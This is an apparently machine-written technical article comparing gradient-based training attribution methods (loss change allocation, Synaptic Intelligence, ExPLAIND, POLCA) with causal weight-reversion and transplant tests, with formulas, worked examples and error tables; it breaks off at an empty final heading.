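# When gradient-based training attributions disagree with causal contribution

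## What a training attribution and a causal test each measure

Training changes a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Afterwards, the network may refuse requests it used to answer, or hold to a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. Researchers have two broad ways of finding out which parts of the network account for such changes in behavior. A *training attribution* divides the change in some measured quantity among the parts, by multiplying how far each part moved during training by how sensitive the quantity was to that movement. In a *causal test*, the researcher alters one part of the network, for example by restoring its old values, and measures the effect.

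Training attributions and causal tests both give each part a score. The two sets of scores can differ a good deal, even though either can look like a ranking by importance. Choosing between them requires knowing what quantity each score measures.

### From the gradient to a component score

Training works by lowering a number, the *loss*, which is high when the network's outputs are far from the ones its trainers want. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry for each parameter. The entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. In one training step, the software computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. In the simplest version,

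$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t ,$$

where $\theta_t$ holds all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient on the batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Most training runs add refinements such as momentum, which mixes in gradients from earlier steps, so a parameter can travel the wrong way for a while. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment. The difference between two checkpoints, or between two steps, is the *update*, $\Delta\theta$.

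Individual parameters are too numerous and too small to interpret, so researchers score *components*: a layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), an MLP neuron (a unit that processes each position separately) or a row of a weight matrix. Researchers partly choose where a component begins and ends. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the query and output matrices as part of a head, because in some models several heads share the key and value matrices. A study that included all four could report a different score for the same head.

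Three kinds of training matter most for alignment. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers that the trainers supply. Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known form, uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each produces a weight update that researchers can split into parts. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), for instance, treats preference tuning as a set of additive patches, one for each weight matrix, and deletes, isolates or swaps them.

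### Choosing the behaviour measure

Training loss seldom measures the behaviour that people care about, so most studies need a separate measure of that behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) gives each checkpoint in a sequence a behaviour value, and defines a behavioural shift as a change in that value between successive checkpoints that exceeds a threshold fixed for the application. In the paper's invented example, three successive versions of a medical assistant correctly tell users to seek urgent help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift and calls for an explanation.

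Gradients work poorly with a refusal rate because it is calculated by sampling answers and counting refusals, and a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers therefore often substitute a smooth quantity such as the *logit difference*, the gap between the raw scores that a model gives to two possible next words. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a fixed right answer and a fixed wrong one, which equals the logit difference when the answers are one word long. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished answer.

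If the attribution is for a logit difference and the causal test measures a refusal rate, the two can disagree simply because they measure different quantities. For example, a component may widen the gap between the logits of two answers that were already far apart, which changes the logit difference but not the refusal rate.

### Four things called importance

The easiest thing to find out is which component moved most. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) computes the relative weight change of each layer,

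$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the layer's weights before and after fine-tuning and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. In the network that it examines, a model of orbital trajectories, the early blocks changed by less than 2% and the deep ones by more than 10%. Such a figure leaves open whether the movement did any good. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found more than 70% of the total update in fewer than 1% of the parameters of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Its authors then put the most-changed parameters back to their old values, a few at a time, and concluded that a significant share of the updates did nothing for performance or even harmed it.

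A different matter is whose movement lowered the loss along the way. For a short step the change in loss is approximately the sum, over all parameters, of gradient times movement. A component's share is the part of that sum that runs over its own parameters:

$$s_c = \sum_{i \in c} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\, \Delta\theta_i .$$

A negative $s_c$ means that the component's movement lowered the loss. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) rewrites the sum for a whole network as the length of the update, times the length of the gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. The same identity holds inside one component, so a component can move farther than another and receive less credit. For example, a head that moves 2 units where the gradient has length 0.1 and the cosine is −0.1 scores −0.02. A neuron that moves only 0.2 units, with a gradient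 of length 1 and a cosine of −0.9, scores −0.18, which is nine times the head's score. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limiting case, in which two parameters both move but the loss slopes along only one of them, and that one receives all the credit. The paper's method, loss change allocation, adds up such products over all of training. Replacing the loss $L$ with a smooth behaviour measure gives an attribution of the behaviour.

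Neither quantity settles whose change is needed for the new behaviour, or sufficient for it. That takes an intervention on the weights. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, give a formula for each. Write $A$ for accuracy, $\theta_0$ for the old parameters and $\theta_1$ for the trained ones. Then

$$\text{need}(c) = A(\theta_1) - A(\theta_1 \text{ with } c \text{ set back}),$$

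$$\text{sufficiency}(c) = \frac{A(\theta_0 \text{ with } c \text{ as trained}) - A(\theta_0)}{A(\theta_1) - A(\theta_0)} .$$

The edit in the first formula is a *weight reversion*, and the edit in the second is a *weight transplant*. Liao, Bao and Cao applied both to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after training it to recognise patterns in financial charts. Training raised accuracy from 0.136 to 0.985. Reverting one group of attention weights did not reduce accuracy (a drop of 0.000), yet transplanting the same group alone into the old model raised accuracy to 0.822, which is 0.808 of the whole gain. The group's update was therefore close to sufficient but, by this measure, not necessary. The choice of measure mattered here too, because the same reversion did reduce the margin by which the correct class won.

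Lastly, one can ask which components the finished model's behaviour depends on. Researchers test this by removing or replacing a component's output, through ablation or activation patching, and measuring how much the behaviour changes. The result does not show when the component learned its role. The finished model may still fail without a head that learned its role long before alignment training began. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a similar case. In the aligned models it examines, the tendency to give up an answer when the prompt hints at another depends on a small set of heads. Copying the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the aligned model barely changes this tendency, so the difference that alignment made does not lie in those weights.

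### Neighbouring methods that are easy to confuse

Much of the published evidence on gradient scores concerns activations, the values a component computes on a particular input, rather than parameters, which stay the same across inputs. The usual activation score, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient with respect to a component's activation by the difference between that activation on two inputs, such as a prompt and a corrupted copy of it. This estimates the effect of activation patching in a single model. The parameter score multiplies the gradient with respect to the weights by the difference in weights between two checkpoints. When the gradient comes from the earlier checkpoint, this score estimates the effect of a weight transplant. Arora and colleagues distinguish the two scores by whether they compare pairs of inputs or pairs of checkpoints.

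The two formulas look alike, so a result about one is easily misapplied to the other. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, report that the layers that change most in fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the task. "Change" in their study refers to attention patterns and internal representations, and "importance" is an activation-gradient estimate, which they checked by patching the top-ranked connections. The finding concerns what the finished model depends on. Their comparison did not measure how far each layer's weights moved, so it does not show that large weight updates and causal contribution diverge.

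Attribution to training examples is also closely related to attribution to model components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features, to training data and to model components, and argue that all three rely on the same few techniques. A plain training step shows the link between data and components. The update is a sum of contributions from the examples in the batch, and the loss change is a sum over parameters, so one step yields a table with a row for each example and a column for each parameter. A component's score is the sum of its columns, and an example's score is the sum of its row, which is in essence what TracIn, a data-attribution method, accumulates over training. The two sets of scores have the same total but divide it differently, by component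 and by example. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect the two kinds of attribution by tracing particular attention heads back to the training examples that helped to form them. They found that removing or adding such examples altered how the heads emerged.

### How to compare two rankings

Scores from different methods rarely share a unit. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about explanations based on input features, and 24 considered the raw values from different methods not directly comparable. The data scientists instead compared the set of top features, their order and their signs. Krishna, Han and colleagues used these answers to build statistics that work equally well for components.

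The table shows five components of an imaginary network. The attribution column shows how much of the fall in loss is attributed to each component, with the sign flipped so that a positive number means the component lowered the loss. The reversion column shows how much the loss rises when we restore the component's old weights.

| Component | Attribution | Rank | Reversion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
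| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 3 |
| D | 0.07 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |
| E | −0.03 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 |

*Spearman rank correlation* is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a component's two ranks and $n$ is the number of components. Here the squared differences are 16, 1, 0, 4 and 1, so the correlation is −0.10. When component A is left out, the correlation among the other four is 0.80. Nearly all the disagreement comes from A, so the overall correlation alone is not enough reason to reject the attribution method.

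The *top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-scoring components that both lists contain. For k = 3 the lists share B and C, an overlap of two thirds. This is only slightly above chance, since random lists of three from five components would overlap by 0.6 on average. With hundreds of heads and a k of 20, chance overlap is only a few per cent, so two thirds would be far above it. Large networks also have many components with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise but still counts in a Spearman correlation. It makes sense to report both the overlap and the correlation.

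*Agreement of sign* is the share of components for which both methods give the same direction, which is four out of five in the table. (Krishna, Han and colleagues count only components that appear in both top-k sets.) The exception is component E. According to the attribution, its movement raised the loss slightly, but undoing that movement makes the finished network worse.

### Why the rankings differ

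Component A gets the most credit, but reverting it barely raises the loss. There are two possible explanations. The first is that its attribution may be wrong. Suppose a single parameter moves from 0 to 1 and the loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$. The gradient at the start is −2, so gradient times movement predicts a fall of 2. The loss actually falls by 1, because the slope flattens as the parameter moves. This error is numerical, and evaluating the gradient at more points along the path reduces it.

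Each activation score estimates a specific patching effect that researchers can also measure directly, so they can check the score's numerical error. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimate and measurement ($R^2$ = 0.27). Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two in a pair of robot-control models. The Spearman correlation was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, where for some layers the estimate was near zero or slightly positive while the measured effect was strongly negative. Accurate estimates in one model therefore don't show that the same formula will be accurate in another.

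The other possibility is that both numbers for component A are right. Its movement may have lowered the loss during training, while other components learned enough to do without it, much as in the chart-reading CLIP model. Computing the attribution more accurately won't remove this kind of difference, because the attribution measures how much A's movement lowered the loss during training, while the reversion measures how much the final model depends on that movement. Sun and colleagues interpret their own results this way. Activation patching and weight transplants picked out largely different components, and they regard the small overlap as expected because the two interventions "probe different causal objects". A finer computation of the attribution can tell the two cases apart. If A's score drops towards zero, the first estimate was wrong, but if it stays at 0.40, the attribution and the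 reversion are measuring different things.

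## Computing attributions from every training step

The most precise training attribution follows the parameters through every step of a run and adds up each component's share of the change. The arithmetic is simple, but whether the scores are meaningful depends mostly on which examples supply the gradient and how the optimiser turns gradients into parameter updates.

### From one step to a whole run

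During training the parameters trace a curve $C$ from their starting values $\theta_0$ to their final values $\theta_T$. Over a very short stretch of the curve, the loss changes by gradient times movement, summed over all parameters. Adding up the stretches gives

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \int_C \nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta = \sum_i \int_C \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\, d\theta_i .$$

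The first equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along a curve. The second expands the dot product into a sum, which makes the attribution possible because each term belongs to a single parameter and the terms add up to the whole change in loss.

Every curve between the same two endpoints gives the same total, but different curves can divide it differently among the parameters. Suppose the loss is $1 - \theta_1\theta_2$ and both parameters go from 0 to 1, so the loss falls from 1 to 0. If they move together at the same speed, each receives −½. If $\theta_1$ moves first, the loss stays at 1 while it moves, because $\theta_2$ is still 0, and $\theta_2$ then receives the whole −1. Loss change allocation (LCA) uses the curve that training took, so its scores depend on the order in which the parameters changed.

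Real training moves in separate steps. For step $t$ and parameter $i$, the simplest estimate of the share is

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\,(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}).$$

A run of $T$ steps on $K$ parameters produces a table with $T$ rows and $K$ columns. The sum of a row estimates the change in loss during one step, and the sum of a column gives one parameter's total for the run. A component's score is the sum of its parameters' totals. A negative score means a fall in loss, which Lan and colleagues call "helping". They call the opposite "hurting". LCA entries are signed and in the same unit as the loss, unlike importance measures such as Fisher information, which averages squared gradients and is never negative.

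### Loss change allocation as a procedure

Lan and colleagues compute the table as follows.

1. Train as usual, keeping the parameters from before and after each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss over the whole training set at the start of the step, at its midpoint and at its end.
3. Average the three gradients with weights 1, 4 and 1:

$$\bar g_t = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\nabla L(\theta_t) + 4\,\nabla L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_t+\theta_{t+1}}{2}\right) + \nabla L(\theta_{t+1})\right].$$

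4. Multiply each entry of $\bar g_t$ by the movement of its parameter.
5. Add up the products and compare the sum with the measured change in loss. If the two differ by 0.001 or more, halve the step, apply the same rule to each half, and repeat until the error is small enough.

The weights come from Simpson's rule, a standard formula for the area under a curve, which here coincides with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. In the earlier example, where the loss is $(\theta-1)^2$ and $\theta$ moves from 0 to 1, the three gradients are −2, −1 and 0. Their weighted average is −1, which equals the change in loss, whereas the starting gradient alone gave −2. Adding the midpoint doubles the number of gradients to compute, since the end of one step is also the start of the next. Estimates that used only one gradient per step consistently overstated the fall in loss.

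The 2019 experiments covered two networks that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and two that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10). The largest had about 1.4 million parameters. On an average step, between 50% and 58% of the parameters with a nonzero score helped, and the rest hurt. In ResNet-20, one of the photograph classifiers, 50.7% helped when the network was trained using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. A typical parameter helped on about half of the steps and hurt on the others, so the helpful parameters were not a fixed group.

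Oscillation explains much of this pattern. A parameter helps lower the loss as it moves towards the bottom of a valley. Momentum then carries it past the bottom, and it raises the loss until it turns around. In ResNet-20 the average parameter changed direction every 6.7 steps. A component's score is therefore often a small difference between large helpful and harmful terms. If the helpful terms add up to −10 and the harmful ones to +9.5, the score is −0.5, and overestimating the size of the helpful terms by 5% doubles it.

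Over ten runs of ResNet-20 with SGD, the first and last layers had positive totals, meaning that they hurt training, while every other layer had a negative total. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late. With a momentum setting of 0.9, the gradients behind each update are nine steps old on average. As they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, its total moved almost linearly from positive to negative, and the neighbouring layers began to hurt instead. The effect varied with the network and the optimiser, and freezing the layers that hurt had mixed results. A positive total can therefore reflect a layer's timing relative to the other layers, and it is weak evidence that the layer learned something harmful.

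Layers also tended to make progress on the same steps. In the simplest digit network, all three layers shared 12 of the 20 steps on which each made the most progress. A component whose score jumps just as a behaviour appears may therefore not be responsible for it, because other components' scores may well jump then too.

### When one batch supplies both the update and the gradient

Calculating a gradient over the whole training set at every step takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to multiply each update by the small-batch gradient that training already computes. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) did this in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, two years before LCA. They wanted to train a network on one task after another without erasing what it had learned from the earlier ones. Their method, Synaptic Intelligence, keeps a running sum of gradient times update for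 each parameter, with the sign reversed so that a positive score means a fall in loss. When a new task begins, it penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to its score divided by the squared distance the parameter had moved. Zenke and colleagues noted that noise in the batch gradient would typically make the scores too large.

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, worked out how the error arises. For a single parameter, let $g$ be the gradient over all the data and $\sigma$ the random deviation of one batch from it, so that the batch gradient is $g+\sigma$. Plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameter by $-\eta(g+\sigma)$. To first order, the correct credit for this movement is $\eta\, g(g+\sigma)$, which averages $\eta g^2$ because $\sigma$ averages zero. If the same batch also supplies the gradient, the credit becomes

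$$\eta\,(g+\sigma)^2, \qquad\text{which averages}\qquad \eta\left(g^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\right).$$

The extra term is never negative, so it accumulates instead of averaging out. For example, a parameter with no real effect on the loss has $g = 0$, but its batch gradient might be randomly +1 or −1. Its value then changes at random without improving the model, yet it is credited with $\eta$ on every step, or $1000\eta$ after a thousand steps. A small step along a batch's gradient does lower the loss on that batch, but it is a mistake to count this as progress on the data as a whole.

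A second, independently drawn batch removes the bias. If its deviation is $\sigma'$, the credit is $\eta(g+\sigma')(g+\sigma)$, which again averages to $\eta g^2$ because the two deviations are unrelated. The credit from any single step is still noisy, but the noise tends to cancel over many steps.

In Benzing's experiments, the corrected sum almost matched the one computed with full gradients, whereas the bias in the original method was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. Benzing then tested three versions of the score on the problem Zenke and colleagues designed it for. In Permuted MNIST, a network learns ten digit-reading tasks in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. In Split CIFAR, it learns six sets of ten image classes in turn. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

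| Score used to protect parameters | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one batch for both | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Bias alone | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Unbiased, independent batch | 96.3% | 72.5% |

The bias alone did as well as the full score, and removing it made the results worse. Benzing argues that the bias works because it approximates the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to each parameter, and sensitive parameters are worth protecting. If so, Synaptic Intelligence should do worse when batches are larger and less noisy. With batches of 2,048 examples instead of 256, its accuracy fell to 96.2% and 70.0%, while a score designed to estimate the Fisher information directly kept 97.1% and 74.4%.

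An attribution computed from the gradients logged during training may therefore mostly rank components by gradient noise. Such a ranking can still be useful, so good results in an application are weak evidence that a score measures contribution to learning.

### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Most language models train with AdamW, whose updates can look quite unlike the current gradient. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Leaving out small corrections, each parameter moves by

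$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} - \eta\lambda\theta .$$

The average $m$ carries momentum from earlier batches, and with the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the current batch contributes only a tenth of $m$. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ evens out the step sizes, so a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves about as far as one with a steady gradient of 1. Under plain SGD, the second would move a thousand times as far. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter towards zero with strength $\lambda$, even where the gradient is zero.

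A path attribution stays correct in these cases if it uses the actual parameter movement. Reconstructing the movement as learning rate times gradient would give wrong scores for an AdamW run. Momentum shrinks the minibatch bias, because only a tenth of $m$ comes from the current batch, but doesn't remove it. Benzing trained with Adam and still measured a bias several times the size of the true signal.

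A parameter's actual movement does not show why it moved. For example, a component may have weakened a behaviour because the training examples pushed it to, or because weight decay was shrinking weights that nothing was maintaining. Telling these apart requires splitting the update into the parts due to each cause.

### Scoring parameters, examples and steps together

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, carry out this split. They write each AdamW update as a sum of pieces, one for every training example whose gradient is still present in the momentum average, plus a piece for weight decay. Then they multiply each piece by the gradient of the quantity they want to explain. For a model output $f$ on some input $x$, after $N$ steps,

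$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{s}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} G_{s,i}(x)\,U_{s,i,k} - \sum_{s}\sum_{i} G_{s,i}(x)\,\eta_s\lambda\,\theta_{s,i}.$$

Here $G_{s,i}(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to parameter $i$, averaged along the straight segment between steps $s$ and $s+1$. $U_{s,i,k}$ is the part of that step's update that comes from training example $k$, with its sign reversed. Summing over examples and steps gives a score for each parameter, and summing over parameters and steps gives a score for each example. Examples also influence the scaling factor $\sqrt v$, but the formula takes that factor as given instead of dividing it among them.

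Eichin and colleagues checked the arithmetic by rebuilding the predictions of three small trained networks from the scores. With 100 points on each segment, the rebuilt predictions matched all the models' decisions. With 10 points, they matched at least 99.7% of decisions for two image classifiers but only 74.8% for a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) that had learned addition modulo 113. The number of points that is enough for one network may therefore be far too small for another.

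One experiment tested whether the scores pick out parameters that matter by ranking the weights of a digit classifier by score and setting the lowest-ranked to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With 70% to 99% of weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network as it removes weights. The outputs also stayed closer to the original network's than those of the established method did. Retraining may explain part of this difference, since it can move a network away from the original.

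Pruning is an ablation, so it is an imperfect test of a score for movement during training. In a network trained from small random values, setting a weight to zero undoes most of its training, so the effect of pruning is close to what the score measures. In a fine-tuned language model, setting a weight to zero would also erase the effects of pretraining, so restoring the earlier weights would be a fairer test. Eichin and colleagues describe the scores as statistical, not causal. In their tests, the method attributed behaviour to training examples about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK.

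The researchers also used the scores to follow how the addition network learned. It memorised its training examples by about step 800 but reached full accuracy on new ones only at step 1,939. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The attention and middle layers followed, and the input embeddings gained influence last. They then copied the trained attention layer and the first of the two linear layers into a network with otherwise random weights and trained that network. It generalised within 200 steps, without memorising first. This supports the claim that those layers held a reusable solution, but it doesn't test whether the size of any particular score is correct.

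The largest application was to EuroLLM, a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each of 37 pretraining checkpoints, Eichin and colleagues ran one new update on a batch with a similar mix of data to the original, then divided the resulting change in loss on unseen text among the model's components. The average change was about −0.0006, and the scores reproduced it with an error of less than one part in ten thousand. MLP layers accounted for most of the improvement until about step 60,000, after which attention layers contributed a larger share. Because the scores cover only one update per checkpoint, they describe what the model was ready to learn at that point, but they don't account for all the learning between checkpoints.

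### Scoring directions instead of parameters

A skill may not correspond to any one parameter or head. It may instead lie along a *direction*, a fixed pattern of small changes spread over many parameters. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, adapt LCA to directions with a method called POLCA. For a direction $b$ of length 1 and a single predicted token $x$ (a word or other short piece of text), the main part of the score at step $t$ is

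$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big).$$

The first factor measures how steeply the loss on that token changes along $b$, and the second measures how far training moved along $b$. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. The method periodically searches for the direction along which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions it has already found. It later drops any direction along which the average loss rose over the run. It then adds up each token's scores and groups tokens whose loss along a direction fell at similar times.

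Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a Transformer of about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, and they grouped the digits without using labels for this skill. They used 50 directions and 5,000 predicted digits. In the purest group that POLCA found, 97.3% of the digits required a carry, compared with 79.2% for LCA on individual parameters and 51.4% for ordinary loss curves. Sudden improvements at times when the overall loss looked flat appeared in 35.5% of POLCA's groups, 1.9% of LCA's groups, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

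The comparison with LCA used only the 50 parameters that were largest at the end of training, so it is narrower than it looks. The carrying result doesn't depend much on how the directions are chosen. Fifty random directions produced a group with 90.2% carries, although they revealed late improvements in only 3.1% of groups. The researchers had also tuned the grouping settings on this same addition task.

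In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 26 of 30 directions survived the filter, and 22 of them had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One such group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues judged POLCA by whether its groups matched recognisable skills, not by a causal test such as removing the movement along a direction and checking whether carrying fails. POLCA is also limited because 50 directions span only a small part of a space with 9 million dimensions, and movement outside them receives no score. It is therefore better suited to discovering what a model learned, and when, than to dividing the whole change among heads and layers.

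### Replacing the loss with a behaviour measure

A smooth behaviour measure $M$ can take the place of the loss here too, and the score of component $c$ becomes

$$s_c(M) = \sum_t \sum_{i\in c} \overline{\frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta_i}}\;(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}),$$

where the bar stands for the weighted average over the start, middle and end of the step. Eichin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their method and list suitable choices, among them a single logit, the gap between two logits, and the entropy of the output.

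To study refusal, for instance, a researcher could fix a set of harmful prompts and let $M$ be the average logit difference between a word that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The optimiser still follows the training loss. At each step, the researcher separately computes the gradient of $M$ on the fixed prompts and multiplies it by the parameter change from that step to get the score. A positive score now means that the component made refusal more likely.

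Fixing the prompts also removes the minibatch bias, which arises when the gradient from one batch stands in for the gradient over all the data. Here the calculation uses the exact gradient of the quantity being explained, so the scores add up to the measured change in $M$, apart from the error of the averaging rule. The scores describe only those prompts, so a small or unusual set can give precise scores that do not carry over to other requests. Computing scores for a second set helps show whether they do. Lan and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, between training and validation loss, to find layers that overfit.

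### What to log and what it costs

At minimum, computing the attributions requires recording how every parameter changed at every step and the gradient of the chosen measure. Attributing those changes to their causes also requires the learning rate, the weight-decay strength, both of AdamW's running averages, and a record of which examples were in each batch. If training uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, it makes sense to compute the measure's gradient with dropout off, as Benzing did for the photograph tasks.

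Storing a score for every parameter quickly becomes impractical. Lan and colleagues needed about 6 megabytes per step for their largest network, or roughly four bytes per parameter. At that rate, the scores for a model with 7 billion parameters would take up 28 gigabytes per step, or 28 terabytes over a thousand steps. Summing the scores within each component during training leaves only a few thousand numbers to store per step, but the researcher must then choose the components and behaviour measures before the run starts. Measuring another behaviour later would require a second run or saved checkpoints.

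Computing time depends mainly on how many examples are used to compute the gradient. With the full training set, the gradients for ResNet-20 took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU, or more than a day for a run of 5,000 steps. Benzing proposed the independent batch to apply LCA to larger models and datasets. If a fixed measurement set is the size of one training batch, the 1, 4, 1 rule adds two gradients per step to the one training already computes, which roughly triples the run's computing time. This is practical for an alignment fine-tune of a few hundred steps but hard to justify for pretraining.

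ExPLAIND takes more compute because it evaluates gradients at 100 points on each segment. For EuroLLM, it took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or about nine hours for all 37. Skipping steps saves time. In the small digit classifier, Eichin and colleagues could leave out almost half of the steps and still reproduce the predictions accurately. They chose which steps to keep by how much the loss had changed on each, so this shortcut still requires a record of the whole run.

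## Computing attributions from a few saved checkpoints

Often only two versions of a model are available, one from before alignment training and one from after it, perhaps with a handful of checkpoints in between. Sun and colleagues work from such a pair and also derive first-order formulas for attention heads. The quickest way to compute an attribution from two checkpoints is to multiply the whole update by a single gradient, usually the one at the earlier checkpoint. This first-order score ignores how the gradient changed between the checkpoints, which computing more gradients can correct. It also ignores the path the parameters took, which can't be recovered from the two checkpoints alone.

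### Where the linearization error comes from

Write $\Delta$ for the update and $g$ for the gradient at the earlier checkpoint. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient for parameter $i$ changes when parameter $j$ moves. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$L(\theta_0+\Delta)-L(\theta_0) = g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta + \dots$$

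The term $g\cdot\Delta$ is the sum of the first-order scores. The $H$ term is the main part of the linearization error, and the dots stand for third and higher powers of the update. Doubling the update doubles the first-order scores but quadruples the $H$ term, so the error doubles relative to the scores. If the loss curves upwards along the update, the $H$ term is positive and the first-order scores overstate the fall in loss.

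Grouping the parameters into components splits the error into two kinds of terms:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta = \sum_c \tfrac12\,\Delta_c^\top H_{cc}\,\Delta_c + \sum_{c<d}\Delta_c^\top H_{cd}\,\Delta_d .$$

The terms in the first sum come from a component's movement changing its own gradient, and the cross terms in the second sum come from one component's movement changing another's gradient. A network with 1,000 components has 1,000 terms in the first sum and 499,500 in the second, so the cross terms can matter even when each is small.

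In the earlier example with loss $1-\theta_1\theta_2$, the whole change in loss comes from the cross term $\theta_1\theta_2$. Both gradients are zero at the start, so both first-order scores are zero, yet the loss falls by 1 when both parameters reach 1.

The same thing happens in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models while training fewer parameters. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to the frozen one. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero as well. A first-order score computed at the start of training would therefore be zero for $A$, whatever it learned later. Scoring the product $BA$ makes more sense because it is the actual change in the weights.

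### Errors between consecutive steps

Lan and colleagues measured the linearization error over the shortest possible interval, a single training step. They summed the first-order scores over whole runs and compared the total with the real change in loss, then did the same for the Runge–Kutta scores that LCA uses. The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of the real change.

| Network and optimiser | First-order | Runge–Kutta |
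|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, SGD without momentum | 4,250% | 0.27% |
| Digits, fully connected, SGD | 171% | 0.001% |
| Digits, fully connected, Adam | 75% | 0.004% |
| Digits, LeNet, SGD | 275% | 0.02% |
| Digits, LeNet, Adam | 499% | 0.03% |
| Photographs, ResNet-20, SGD | 1,190% | 0.03% |
| Photographs, ResNet-20, Adam | 924% | 0.05% |
| Photographs, AllCNN, SGD | 1,372% | 0.14% |
| Photographs, AllCNN, Adam | 973% | 0.07% |

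The first-order totals ranged from 1.75 to more than 40 times the real fall in loss. For ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the average error on a single step was only about 0.01, but the errors mostly had the same sign and accumulated.

Steps that cross a valley in the loss can produce errors of this size. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2$ and one step takes $\theta$ from −1 to 0.9. The starting gradient is −2, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 3.8. The loss actually falls by 0.19, from 1 to 0.81, which is a twentieth of the estimate.

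These networks started from random values and trained with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.5. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes much smaller steps, so its error per step may be far lower. Over a longer interval, the error depends on whether the steps add up or cancel. With constant curvature, ten equal steps in one direction move the parameters ten times as far as one step and produce a hundred times the error. If the ten steps alternate back and forth instead, the parameters end where they began and the error over the interval is zero. So a first-order score is more likely to be badly wrong for a component that moved steadily throughout training than for one that mostly oscillated.

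### A reversed ranking

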